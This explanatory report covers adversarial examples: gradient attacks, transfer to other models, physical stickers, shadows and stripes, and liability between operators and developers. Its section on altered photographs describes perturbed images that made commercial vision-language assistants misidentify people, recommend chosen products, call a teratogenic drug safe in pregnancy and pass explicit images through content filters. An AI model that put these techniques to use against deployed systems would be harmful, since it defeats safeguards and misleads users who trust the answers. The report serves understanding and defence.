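# Adversarial inputs that make classifiers err: why operators may not notice them, and who is liable

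## What an adversarial example is, and who is involved when one causes harm

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "30" or "80" for a photograph of a road sign. The alteration is often so slight that a person would not notice it or would think it unimportant. Researchers have made adversarial examples for images, speech, text, video and computer files. Because classifiers now help to steer vehicles and screen content, their errors can injure people or cost them money. The company running the product may have been unable to tell the altered input from a normal one, and whether that excuses the company from liability is disputed.

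Suppose a delivery company's vans use a sign reader bought from another firm. The reader consists of a camera and a classifier, and the van's speed control follows whatever limit it reports. A stranger puts a few stickers on a 30 km/h sign. People can still read the sign as 30, but the classifier outputs 80, so the van speeds up and injures a pedestrian.

### The definition

Write x for the original input, here the camera image of the clean sign, and x̂ for the altered one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, restricts x̂ to inputs that satisfy

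d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of distance and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The difference between x̂ and x is the perturbation. If the classifier labels x̂ differently from x, then x̂ is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as 80 for 30, is making a targeted attack. If any wrong answer will do, the attack is untargeted, and usually easier.

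Most work on images takes d to be the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. A common budget is ε = 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Another common choice for d is ℓ2, the straight-line length of the whole perturbation.

The definition assumes that x̂ still belongs to the same category as x. If the stranger had painted a convincing 80 over the 30, the classifier would be right to answer 80. A small ε is meant to keep the true category fixed, but it is only a proxy for what people see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose their set of allowed changes to capture whether two images look alike, and leave better notions of likeness to later research. Stickers fit the per-pixel limit badly because they change a few pixels a great deal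 and the rest not at all. "Manipulated input" is the wider term for any input altered to cause an error, whether or not the change is visible.

Tramèr counts an input as robustly classified only if the classifier is right at every point within the same distance ε of it, including the unaltered input. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that meet this condition. Each input has a huge number of points within ε, and misclassifying one is enough to fail the input, so robust accuracy can be far below the accuracy that a developer measures on ordinary photographs.

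### Discovery

In its survey of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective general method for making adversarial examples.

One of the two papers, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), went online only later. The researchers altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as a 7, then tested malicious PDF files. Because deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, they allowed their simulated attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get a malicious file past a simple linear classifier almost every time.

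The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on deep neural networks and coined the name "adversarial example". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong category. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of randomly picked photographs, the network classified every altered version as "ostrich". They suspected that such inputs lie in rare pockets that ordinary sampling seldom finds.

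### Why many tiny changes add up

A simpler explanation followed within a year, and arithmetic can show it. Suppose the sign reader had only two categories, 30 and 80. It receives the image as 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the products. A total above zero means 30, and a total below zero means 80. The clean sign scores +0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every value with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a thousand changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5. The answer changes to 80, though no value has moved by more than a hundredth of the range from black to white.

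*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on each input, the worst-case shift is εmn. With the same limit on each pixel, an attacker can therefore cause a larger shift in an image with more pixels.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size here. If the attacker changed each value by 0.01 up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical net shift would be about 0.03 instead of 1.0. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, aimed at a particular classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. A developer can therefore test a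 sign reader on thousands of dirty and faded signs and learn little about how it will perform against an attacker who chooses the direction of the changes.

A sticker can have the same effect by changing fewer values by a larger amount. Changing only 40 of the 1,000 values by 0.25 each again moves the total by 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.0.

### Two ways to find the perturbation

An attacker uses the gradient of a deep network because the network has no single list of weights to read off. The loss, L, is a number that is large when the network's answer is badly wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. Developers use the same routine to compute gradients during training, so an attacker who has a copy of the network can get ∇ₓL with little computation.

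The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct category, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel changes by the full ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. For the weighted sum above, the formula gives exactly the perturbation worked out by hand. For a deep network it is an approximation, but often a good enough one. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misread 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so operators cannot rely on low confidence scores to reveal such errors.

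Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The attacker starts at or near x, moves each pixel by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. After each step, a correction, written Π, returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. Biggio and colleagues' procedure already had the same basic structure. Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to use the method as a benchmark. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and reached very similar loss values every time, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. An attacker designing a sticker can use the same loop with a different correction, which allows large changes inside a small patch and none outside it.

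It is less settled how well the weighted sum explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which trained networks were markedly less linear along the fast-gradient direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' account. But the attack doesn't need full linearity, only a slope that keeps pointing roughly the same way over a short distance.

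Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this holds for a broad family of image networks with random weights. The simplified version of their proof has three ingredients:

- the network's score at the input is at most some constant a away from zero;
- the slope there is at least some constant C;
- within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by no more than C/3.

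Moving that distance downhill then lowers the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive score turns negative. In the full theorem, a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%. For a typical image with a million pixel values, the step is roughly a thousandth of the range per value, times a constant that depends on the network's design. The theorem covers untrained networks with smooth internal functions and a fixed number of layers, so it does not settle whether a commercial sign reader has the same weakness. But because it applies to networks before any training, adversarial examples are hard to blame on a training mistake.

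### Why a perturbation carries over to another model

The stranger with the stickers probably has no copy of the van's classifier, but a transfer attack doesn't require one. The attacker prepares the perturbation on a different model that they can inspect, then uses it against the van's classifier.

In the weighted-sum example, suppose a second firm has trained its own reader, which also scores the clean sign at +0.5. Its weights are the same size as the first reader's, and they match in being positive or negative on 800 of the 1,000 inputs. The perturbation made for the first reader pushes the second one's total down on 800 inputs and up on 200, for a net fall of 0.6. The score drops to −0.1, so the second reader also answers 80. If the weights' signs had matched on only half the inputs, the total would not have changed. How well a perturbation transfers depends on how alike the two models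 are, and models trained for the same job on similar data tend to be alike. Goodfellow and colleagues give much the same explanation.

Measured transfer rates vary as widely as the arithmetic suggests. When Szegedy and colleagues fed altered digits made for one classifier to five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a similar spread in small artificial networks by varying how strongly the training inputs were correlated. They start from the premise that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Weakly constrained networks arranged their overlaps differently in each training run, and 5% of attacks transferred, whereas strong correlations forced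 nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred. Ordinary image classifiers also developed similar overlaps across training runs. Stevinson and colleagues present the overlap as one sufficient cause of adversarial examples among several.

In the extreme case, two models compute exactly the same function, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that any altered input that fools one then fools the other. An attacker who buys the same sign reader with the same software has an identical model. Distance, angle and light will still vary between approaches, but the stickers threaten every van in the fleet that passes the sign.

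An attacker without such a copy can build a stand-in. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, using the target's answers as labels. Attacks prepared on the stand-in succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of the target. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled current commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by using plain projected gradient descent on public models.

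### Other failures that look similar

If a van misreads a 30 speed limit sign as 80, the cause may not be an adversarial example. The cause matters because it determines who did something wrong and when.

Ordinary errors have no attacker behind them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by Microsoft and Harvard researchers for engineers and lawyers, lists tilted or noisy images and incomplete testing among the unintended failures. An error caused by graffiti from someone who has never heard of classifiers is also ordinary, even if the classifier's output is the same as it would be in an attack.

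Poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is still training the classifier. Someone adds false or altered examples to the training data, and the finished product has the resulting fault wherever it is used. One kind of poisoning, the backdoor attack, closely resembles the van case. The poisoned classifier behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears, and that pattern could be a sticker. The sticker on the sign and the injury might look the same in both cases, but with a backdoor, someone tampered with the product before the delivery company bought it.

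In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides a command in a web page or an image, and a system that follows instructions in language carries it out. A sign reader that can only return a speed limit is not vulnerable because it doesn't follow such instructions. Systems that answer questions about pictures are vulnerable to both prompt injection and adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their perturbations from prompt injection because they change what the system recognizes in a picture, but not its instructions. Perturbations that cause misrecognition also transfer consistently from one model to another, while injections hidden in images transfer unreliably.

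Finally, someone might break into the van's computer with a stolen password or a corrupted software update. NIST leaves attacks of this kind to conventional cybersecurity. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' tables, exploiting a software flaw violates the usual technical notion of authorised access, but a perturbation does not, because the attacker sends an image through the same channel as any legitimate user and needs no special privileges. This is a technical distinction, and a court may see it differently, although the stranger in the example never touches the van.

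### The four parties

| Party | In the example | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The stranger with the stickers | The sign, and any public or purchased model that resembles the van's | The sign, and nothing inside the van |
| Operator | The delivery company | The limit the reader reported, where and when, and the camera image if the van keeps it | Routes, speed caps, and whether a map or a driver must confirm a reading |
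| Developer | The firm that built the sign reader | The classifier's weights, its training images and its test results | The classifier, before sale and through updates |
| Injured person | The pedestrian | The van, too late | Nothing |

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when they have little or none, and gray-box when their knowledge falls in between. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the access that normal users have. Attackers can also test their methods beforehand. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone targeting an online assistant can try perturbations in private until one works. The stranger could likewise use a second-hand van and a sign on a private road to test the stickers before using them in an attack.

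The developer can run white-box attacks on its own product at any time to find out how easily the reader fails. But it cannot see the sign the van encountered that morning unless the vans send their images back. The delivery company's van was at the sign and may have a picture of it, but the company bought the reader as a sealed component, so it cannot compute a gradient or retrain the reader. It could add a program that tries to flag manipulated inputs, or ask the developer for robust accuracy figures before buying.

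One company can hold more than one of these roles. A company that builds and runs its own vans, for example, is both developer and operator. A role can also be divided among several firms, as when one trains the classifier, a second builds it into a camera unit and a third fits the unit to the van. In every case, the pedestrian has had no dealings with any of these firms, and someone else holds the records that would show why the van sped up.

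## How well manipulated inputs work against products in use

A classifier's mistake injures someone only if the rest of the product acts on it. As the delivery company's van approaches the sign, its camera takes many pictures, and other software may compare the readings before the speed control responds. The stickers have to cause errors in enough of those pictures to get past any such check. Most published success rates describe the classifier alone, so they are a poor guide to how often a van would speed up.

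Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Some newer work also doesn't test products in use. For *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a camouflage pattern on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car. The pattern fooled image-recognition models in 66% to 73% of attempts, depending on the type of model, which is a respectable result outside a simulator.

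### From the model to the product

The other parts of a product can keep a classifier's errors from affecting what the product does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier test in which attacks made a car's detector miss more than 70% of what it should have detected. When the researchers ran the complete driving system, with tracking, planning and control, such attacks could fail to change how the car drove. The paper also cites a successful attack on a complete function, in which patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centering leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

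Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered spam defences from the inside. The company checks whether an action comes from a script, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether the account's activity looks abnormal. It classifies the content itself only after these checks. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times. This makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

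A product can also be easier to attack than its classifier. In one attack that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, researchers targeted the step that resizes an image before classification. The resized image showed something different from the original, so the product gave the wrong answer even though the classifier correctly labelled the image it received. A developer who had tested only the classifier would not have found the problem.

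### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on the van example in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four commercial car models against published attacks, running each of 30 combinations of car, sign function and attack three times at 5 mph. The attack had no effect in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate of the attacks was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

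Both successes were against one car's recognition of stop signs. Wang and colleagues tried six set-ups on that function, of which two worked every time and four never did. The 6.67% is therefore an average of rates that were all either 0% or 100%. It is of little use to a company with a single model of van, because its vehicles may all have the weak function or all lack it.

An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so three runs are too few to show that any one combination has no effect. The 84 failures together are stronger evidence. If the 28 combinations shared one true success rate, and it were above about 3.5%, 84 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

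### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues propose a cause they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems store a recognised sign until the car has passed the sign's position, even if the camera loses sight of it.

Memory affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. In a hiding attack, the attacker wants the car to miss a real sign. One correct reading anywhere on the approach puts the sign into memory, so the attack has to work at every moment. In a false-sign attack, the attacker wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, and one wrong reading is enough. If p is the chance of fooling the classifier at any one moment, and the car takes n looks that are independent of each other, then

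hiding attack succeeds overall: pⁿ

false-sign attack succeeds overall: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hiding attack that works on 90% of looks has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of working on all 20 looks. A false-sign attack that works on 10% of looks has about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 looks. To hide the sign on half of all approaches, the attacker would need to fool the classifier on nearly 97% of looks.

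Independence is a simplification, and a generous one. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so stickers that work in one will probably work in the next. Twenty frames might be worth only five independent looks, or in the extreme case one:

| Independent looks | Hiding attack, 90% per look | False-sign attack, 10% per look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
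| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The direction of the effect stays the same, but its size depends on a number that can't be worked out from a published success rate. Speed also matters, because a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but only a little over two at 30 mph. Slow tests give the car more chances to detect the sign despite a hiding attack, so Wang and colleagues' results may understate how well such attacks would work in ordinary traffic.

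The stickers on the 30 sign must both keep the van's sign reader from registering 30 and make it register 80. On a typical approach to the sign, a sign reader with a memory might well store both values. The van's response then depends on which value the software is designed to use, and a cautious developer could choose the lower one.

Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor", and their results support this caution. The stop-sign function that failed had a sign memory, and the one car without one resisted every attack, so something else must have protected that car. A commercial sign reader may differ so much from the academic models these attacks were designed for that the attacks transfer poorly. If that is the reason, the protection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can buy the same car and try to design attacks for its sign reader.

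### Altered photographs and AI assistants

An assistant that answers a question about one uploaded picture gets only one view, unlike a vehicle approaching a sign. Zhang and colleagues attacked six vision-language models that were in production in spring 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These models take a picture and a question and answer in words.

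These were transfer attacks, made with a method about ten years old. Zhang and colleagues chose a source picture for people to see and a target picture or phrase for the model to recognize instead. They then altered the source until several public image models represented it much as they represented the target. In most experiments they changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps, a common limit.

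To measure how often this makes models misidentify people, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. They then asked four of the models who was in each picture, leaving out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to identify people.

| Model | Failed to name the true person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
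| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Making the models fail to recognise a person was much easier than making them identify that person as a specific someone else. When the limit on the perturbation's size was halved from 8 steps to 4, the models almost never identified the person as the chosen target. When it was doubled from 8, they did so considerably more often.

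The refusals were unreliable protection. When Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about an actor's death, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified its subject as Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the headline named the actor.

Zhang and colleagues showed that altered pictures can change product recommendations. Every model they tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but chose the cheaper watch after they altered its picture towards a Rolex. When they put an altered picture of a candy watch into a screenshot of Amazon search results, OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended it as "more premium" than the real smartwatches. They also made a competing product look worse by altering a picture of an Apple Watch towards a toy. That reversed most models' preference with a budget of only 4 steps, perhaps because it is easier to make a product look worse than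 to make a face look like one particular person's. A seller could do the same to a shop listing, but nobody can yet say how often it would work, because these are single cases on chosen pictures.

In the demonstration closest to a physical injury, Zhang and colleagues used a photograph of the packaging of a drug that causes severe birth defects. They altered the photograph so that models would mistake the drug for a prenatal supplement, then asked six models whether it was safe to take in pregnancy. Five said it was, all five times they were asked. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning. Altered pictures also got past content filters at high rates.

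These attacks have practical limits. Printed text makes them harder because the models read it well, so the drug packaging needed a budget of 32 steps, four times the usual one. In a screenshot of a news report, altering only the photograph failed against every model, so Zhang and colleagues also altered the text area. Even then, the attack failed when they asked what the article reported about the person, because the model answered from the text. Long answers can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which an attentive shopper might have found odd. The perturbations are also often faintly visible, especially in high-resolution pictures.

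However, Zhang and colleagues did not systematically retry failures, which a real attacker could do in private. Suppose each altered picture has a 22% chance of producing the chosen name, the rate for the most resistant model in the table. If ten different attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Attempts with the same two faces are surely not independent, so the real figure is lower. But the calculation is the same as the false-sign one, except that the attacker decides how many attempts to make and publishes only the one that worked.

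Checking the answer on the web may not help either. An altered photograph of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Elon Musk.

### Stripes and the measurement of distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift. The software therefore looks for the shift at which the pictures match best. A repeating pattern, such as a row of stripes, matches equally well at several shifts.

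Suppose a pair of cameras calculates distance in metres as 200 divided by the shift in pixels between their two images. A car 10 metres ahead produces a shift of 20 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels fit equally well, and the software may put the car at 13.3 or 8 metres. A program that outputs a distance isn't strictly a classifier, but the operator has the same problem.

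*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida announcement of September 22, 2026, describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's team in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The team reports finding this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the pattern would trigger braking.

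How easy the attack is depends on the pattern. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that a small patch with a simple repeated pattern had little effect, giving an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. They had to optimise the pattern's spacing to fool leading depth-estimation models and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. Rampazzi's team found that a small patch can be enough if it is placed well, but most small patches may still do nothing.

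Rampazzi also points out that the problem can arise without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects have the same kind of pattern. A striped surface found after a crash would therefore not show that anyone had intended harm. The developer would also struggle to call the failure unforeseeable, because ordinary street furniture can cause it.

### Crimes on record

Criminals have fooled recognition systems for money. In the largest case here, Shanghai prosecutors charged two people with a tax fraud that had been running since 2018. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A specially prepared phone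 then fed the videos to a government identity platform in place of the live camera picture. Their shell company used the faked identities to issue false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The loss to the state and the fraudsters' profit could both be far smaller.

Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, describes a group that made videos from still photographs to pass major platforms' face checks, then sold the personal data it obtained. The group reportedly earned 200,000 yuan, and police in Hangzhou arrested four people. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software against a financial platform. He got into 23 accounts, stole 15,996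 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years.

In all of these cases, the criminals gave the software a copy of the face it was checking for, and it matched the face correctly. The check that a living person was in front of the camera failed, and in Shanghai the criminals had bypassed the camera altogether. None of these was an adversarial example in the narrow sense, which uses a small, computed change to make software mistake one face for another.

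Roberts (2019), in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*, reported that testers from the AI company Kneron got past face-recognition terminals in public places with masks and plain photographs.

So far, mainly researchers have used true perturbations to defeat products, as with the stop-sign function, the depth camera and the six assistants. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In later slides on the work, Apruzzese (2023) wrote that the team had found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still discussed attacks like theirs as something that might start to appear.

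An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. If a product's operator mistook an error caused by a manipulated input for an ordinary one, the database would have no entry for it.

### Do real attackers need gradients?

Sceptics argue that criminals have easier ways to get the same result. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this on a commercial detector that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out what had prevented a confident classification of each.

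Simple tricks could account for all of these phishing pages. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped something on 20. Many pages combined several tricks, and some left the logo out. Phishers have used methods like these against text-reading software for decades.

However, the researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A perturbation that works well can produce a wrong answer with high confidence, as the fast gradient sign method did with handwritten digits. The detector would have passed a phishing page altered this way as harmless, and no analyst would have seen it. So the study is good evidence that phishers use crude tricks, but much weaker evidence that they use nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to be completely certain how someone made a page would be to ask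 the attacker.

In a 2021 phishing competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, whose scores they could see. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but this takes many queries, and the rules rewarded using few. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead and needed 320 queries. The work took two people 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, took 12 days and 608 queries. Expertise was enough to evade these detectors, though the rules discouraged contestants from trying to copy them.

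After testing more than 100 of Microsoft's generative AI products, Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) concluded that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives two reasons why gradient-based attacks are hard to use against software that watches network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't inspect or query the software, and the features it measures depend on each other, so an attacker can't adjust them one at a time.

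The argument about access is much weaker for pictures, since Zhang and colleagues needed only public models and an old method. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expense for a criminal lay in building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not in computing the perturbation. That is a fair point about malware, where the criminal needs many attacks, but it applies less to someone who wants one shopping assistant to favour one watch.

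Whether a crude change to an image works depends mostly on who else sees the image. A phisher can blur a logo because victims tolerate it, but a seller who replaced a picture of a cheap watch with one of a Rolex would get complaints from buyers, who would see the wrong watch. Zhang and colleagues' main reply to the sceptics is that when a person sees the same picture that a model processes, and trusts the model's description of it, an attacker gains something from a change that affects only the model.

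On current evidence, the sceptics are right about recorded crime, and their reasons also apply to the road. A stranger who wants vans to speed can unscrew the 30 sign or bolt a printed 80 over it, without knowing anything about classifiers. The stickers make sense only for someone who wants human drivers to keep seeing a 30.

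## What the operator can see before, during and after an attack

Anyone walking past can see the stickers on the 30 sign, but the delivery company's office receives only a line of data containing the number 80. Whether an input is detectable therefore depends on who is looking, when, and with what information. An input is detectable by an observer if that observer would flag it much more often than they flag ordinary inputs. The comparison is needed because someone who flags every image catches every attack without distinguishing attacks from ordinary images.

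Zhang and colleagues build a similar idea into their definition of a successful attack, which requires that the model's response serve the attacker's aim and that a particular observer accept what they see. For a seller's doctored product photo, that observer may be an auditor who inspects the photo weeks later, so it has to pass for a routine submission. When a picture is meant to get past a content filter, the observers are its recipients, who are supposed to see what it shows. Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit photographs that two commercial filters had flagged with average confidence above 98%, and altered them towards pictures of dolls and teddy bears. Both filters then classified the altered versions as "Neutral", with average confidence of about 91%, although people could still see the nudity.

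### Four hard cases

| Manipulated input | Person looking at it | Operator's monitoring at the time | Investigator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel change in an uploaded picture | Often sees nothing odd | An ordinary upload and a confident answer | Can examine it if the operator kept the exact file |
| Sticker that looks like graffiti | Sees it and thinks of vandalism | A speed limit | Finds it if it is still on the sign |
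| Projected image or shaped sunlight | May see it while it lasts | A lane marking or an obstacle | Finds a bare road, and perhaps the equipment |
| Altered sign on a road nobody from the company visits | Local people see it but don't know that vans rely on it | A speed limit, and perhaps a picture that nobody opens | Can go there if the records show which sign it was |

People may notice a sticker on a sign without suspecting an attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured stealth by how many of 121 people thought each image of an altered sign was likely to appear in daily life. Designs with elements such as pandas did well because they resembled street art. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers moved a camera towards printed stop signs,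 and visible alterations fooled the classifiers more often than inconspicuous ones. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer visible changes, especially on remote roads.

An attack that uses light leaves nothing on the sign or the road. Projectors need dim surroundings and a suitable surface, as *SlowPerception* (2024) notes of its own attack, but sunlight works by day. For *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), researchers cut two long slots in a canopy so that the sun cast two bright stripes inside its shadow. A driver-assistance device in a Honda Civic detected the stripes as lane markings and steered the car into cardboard barriers. The set-up cost less than $250, and on a real street the canopy could stand on the attacker's own land.

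### What people notice

Studies disagree widely about how visible perturbations are, and the size limit ε explains only part of the disagreement. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each one was perturbed. Participants mostly missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the images with a limit of 4 steps out of 255 and over 80% of those with a limit of 8. It helped that they had seen examples beforehand and saw each bird in five versions.

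Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) did far worse against a newer attack. Although they knew that some images were perturbed, they recognised 27.4% of the altered images at a limit of 8 and 42% at 16. In a further test, ten people had to pick the 20 most perturbed of 40 images, which four methods had produced with the same limit of 16. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from each of two others. Perturbations with the same limit can therefore differ greatly in visibility, but the test doesn't show how many images people would notice in ordinary use, because everyone had to pick half.

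Patches vary even more in how easily people notice them. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared altered images side by side with the clean originals. They identified the altered image 94.5% of the time for one kind of patch and 4.2% for another.

Some attacks are not bound by the per-pixel limit and make changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate images from six such attacks on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They rated the images from all six attacks as clearly less real than untouched photographs.

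| | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images in the same test | Attack fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visible attack | −1.69 | +1.03 | 92.2% |
| Least visible attack | −0.52 | +0.59 | 8.1% |

Automated measures of image quality ranked the six attacks in almost the reverse order that people did, and rated the most visible attack best. An operator who screened images with these measures would be least suspicious of the ones that people find strangest.

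In all these experiments, people were looking for alterations, which customers and drivers normally don't do. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) studied images that change into a different picture when software resizes them, and only 2 of 78 subjects noted that an attack was present. Subjects who had just learned about the attack found more of the altered images than those who already knew of it, but they also flagged more harmless ones. Training staff to be suspicious may therefore increase false alarms as well as correct detections.

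The test closest to the van example used the sunlight stripes. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, 60 licensed drivers watched simulated drives, believing that the study was about weather, and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. In the clear-day videos, drivers reacted only slightly more often with the stripes (about 20%) than without them (about 14%). On a wet road, 15% reacted to the stripes. The simulated car moved at roughly 10 km/h with no other traffic. Real drivers would have less time to notice the stripes, but more reason to watch the road.

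### Whether perturbations work on people too

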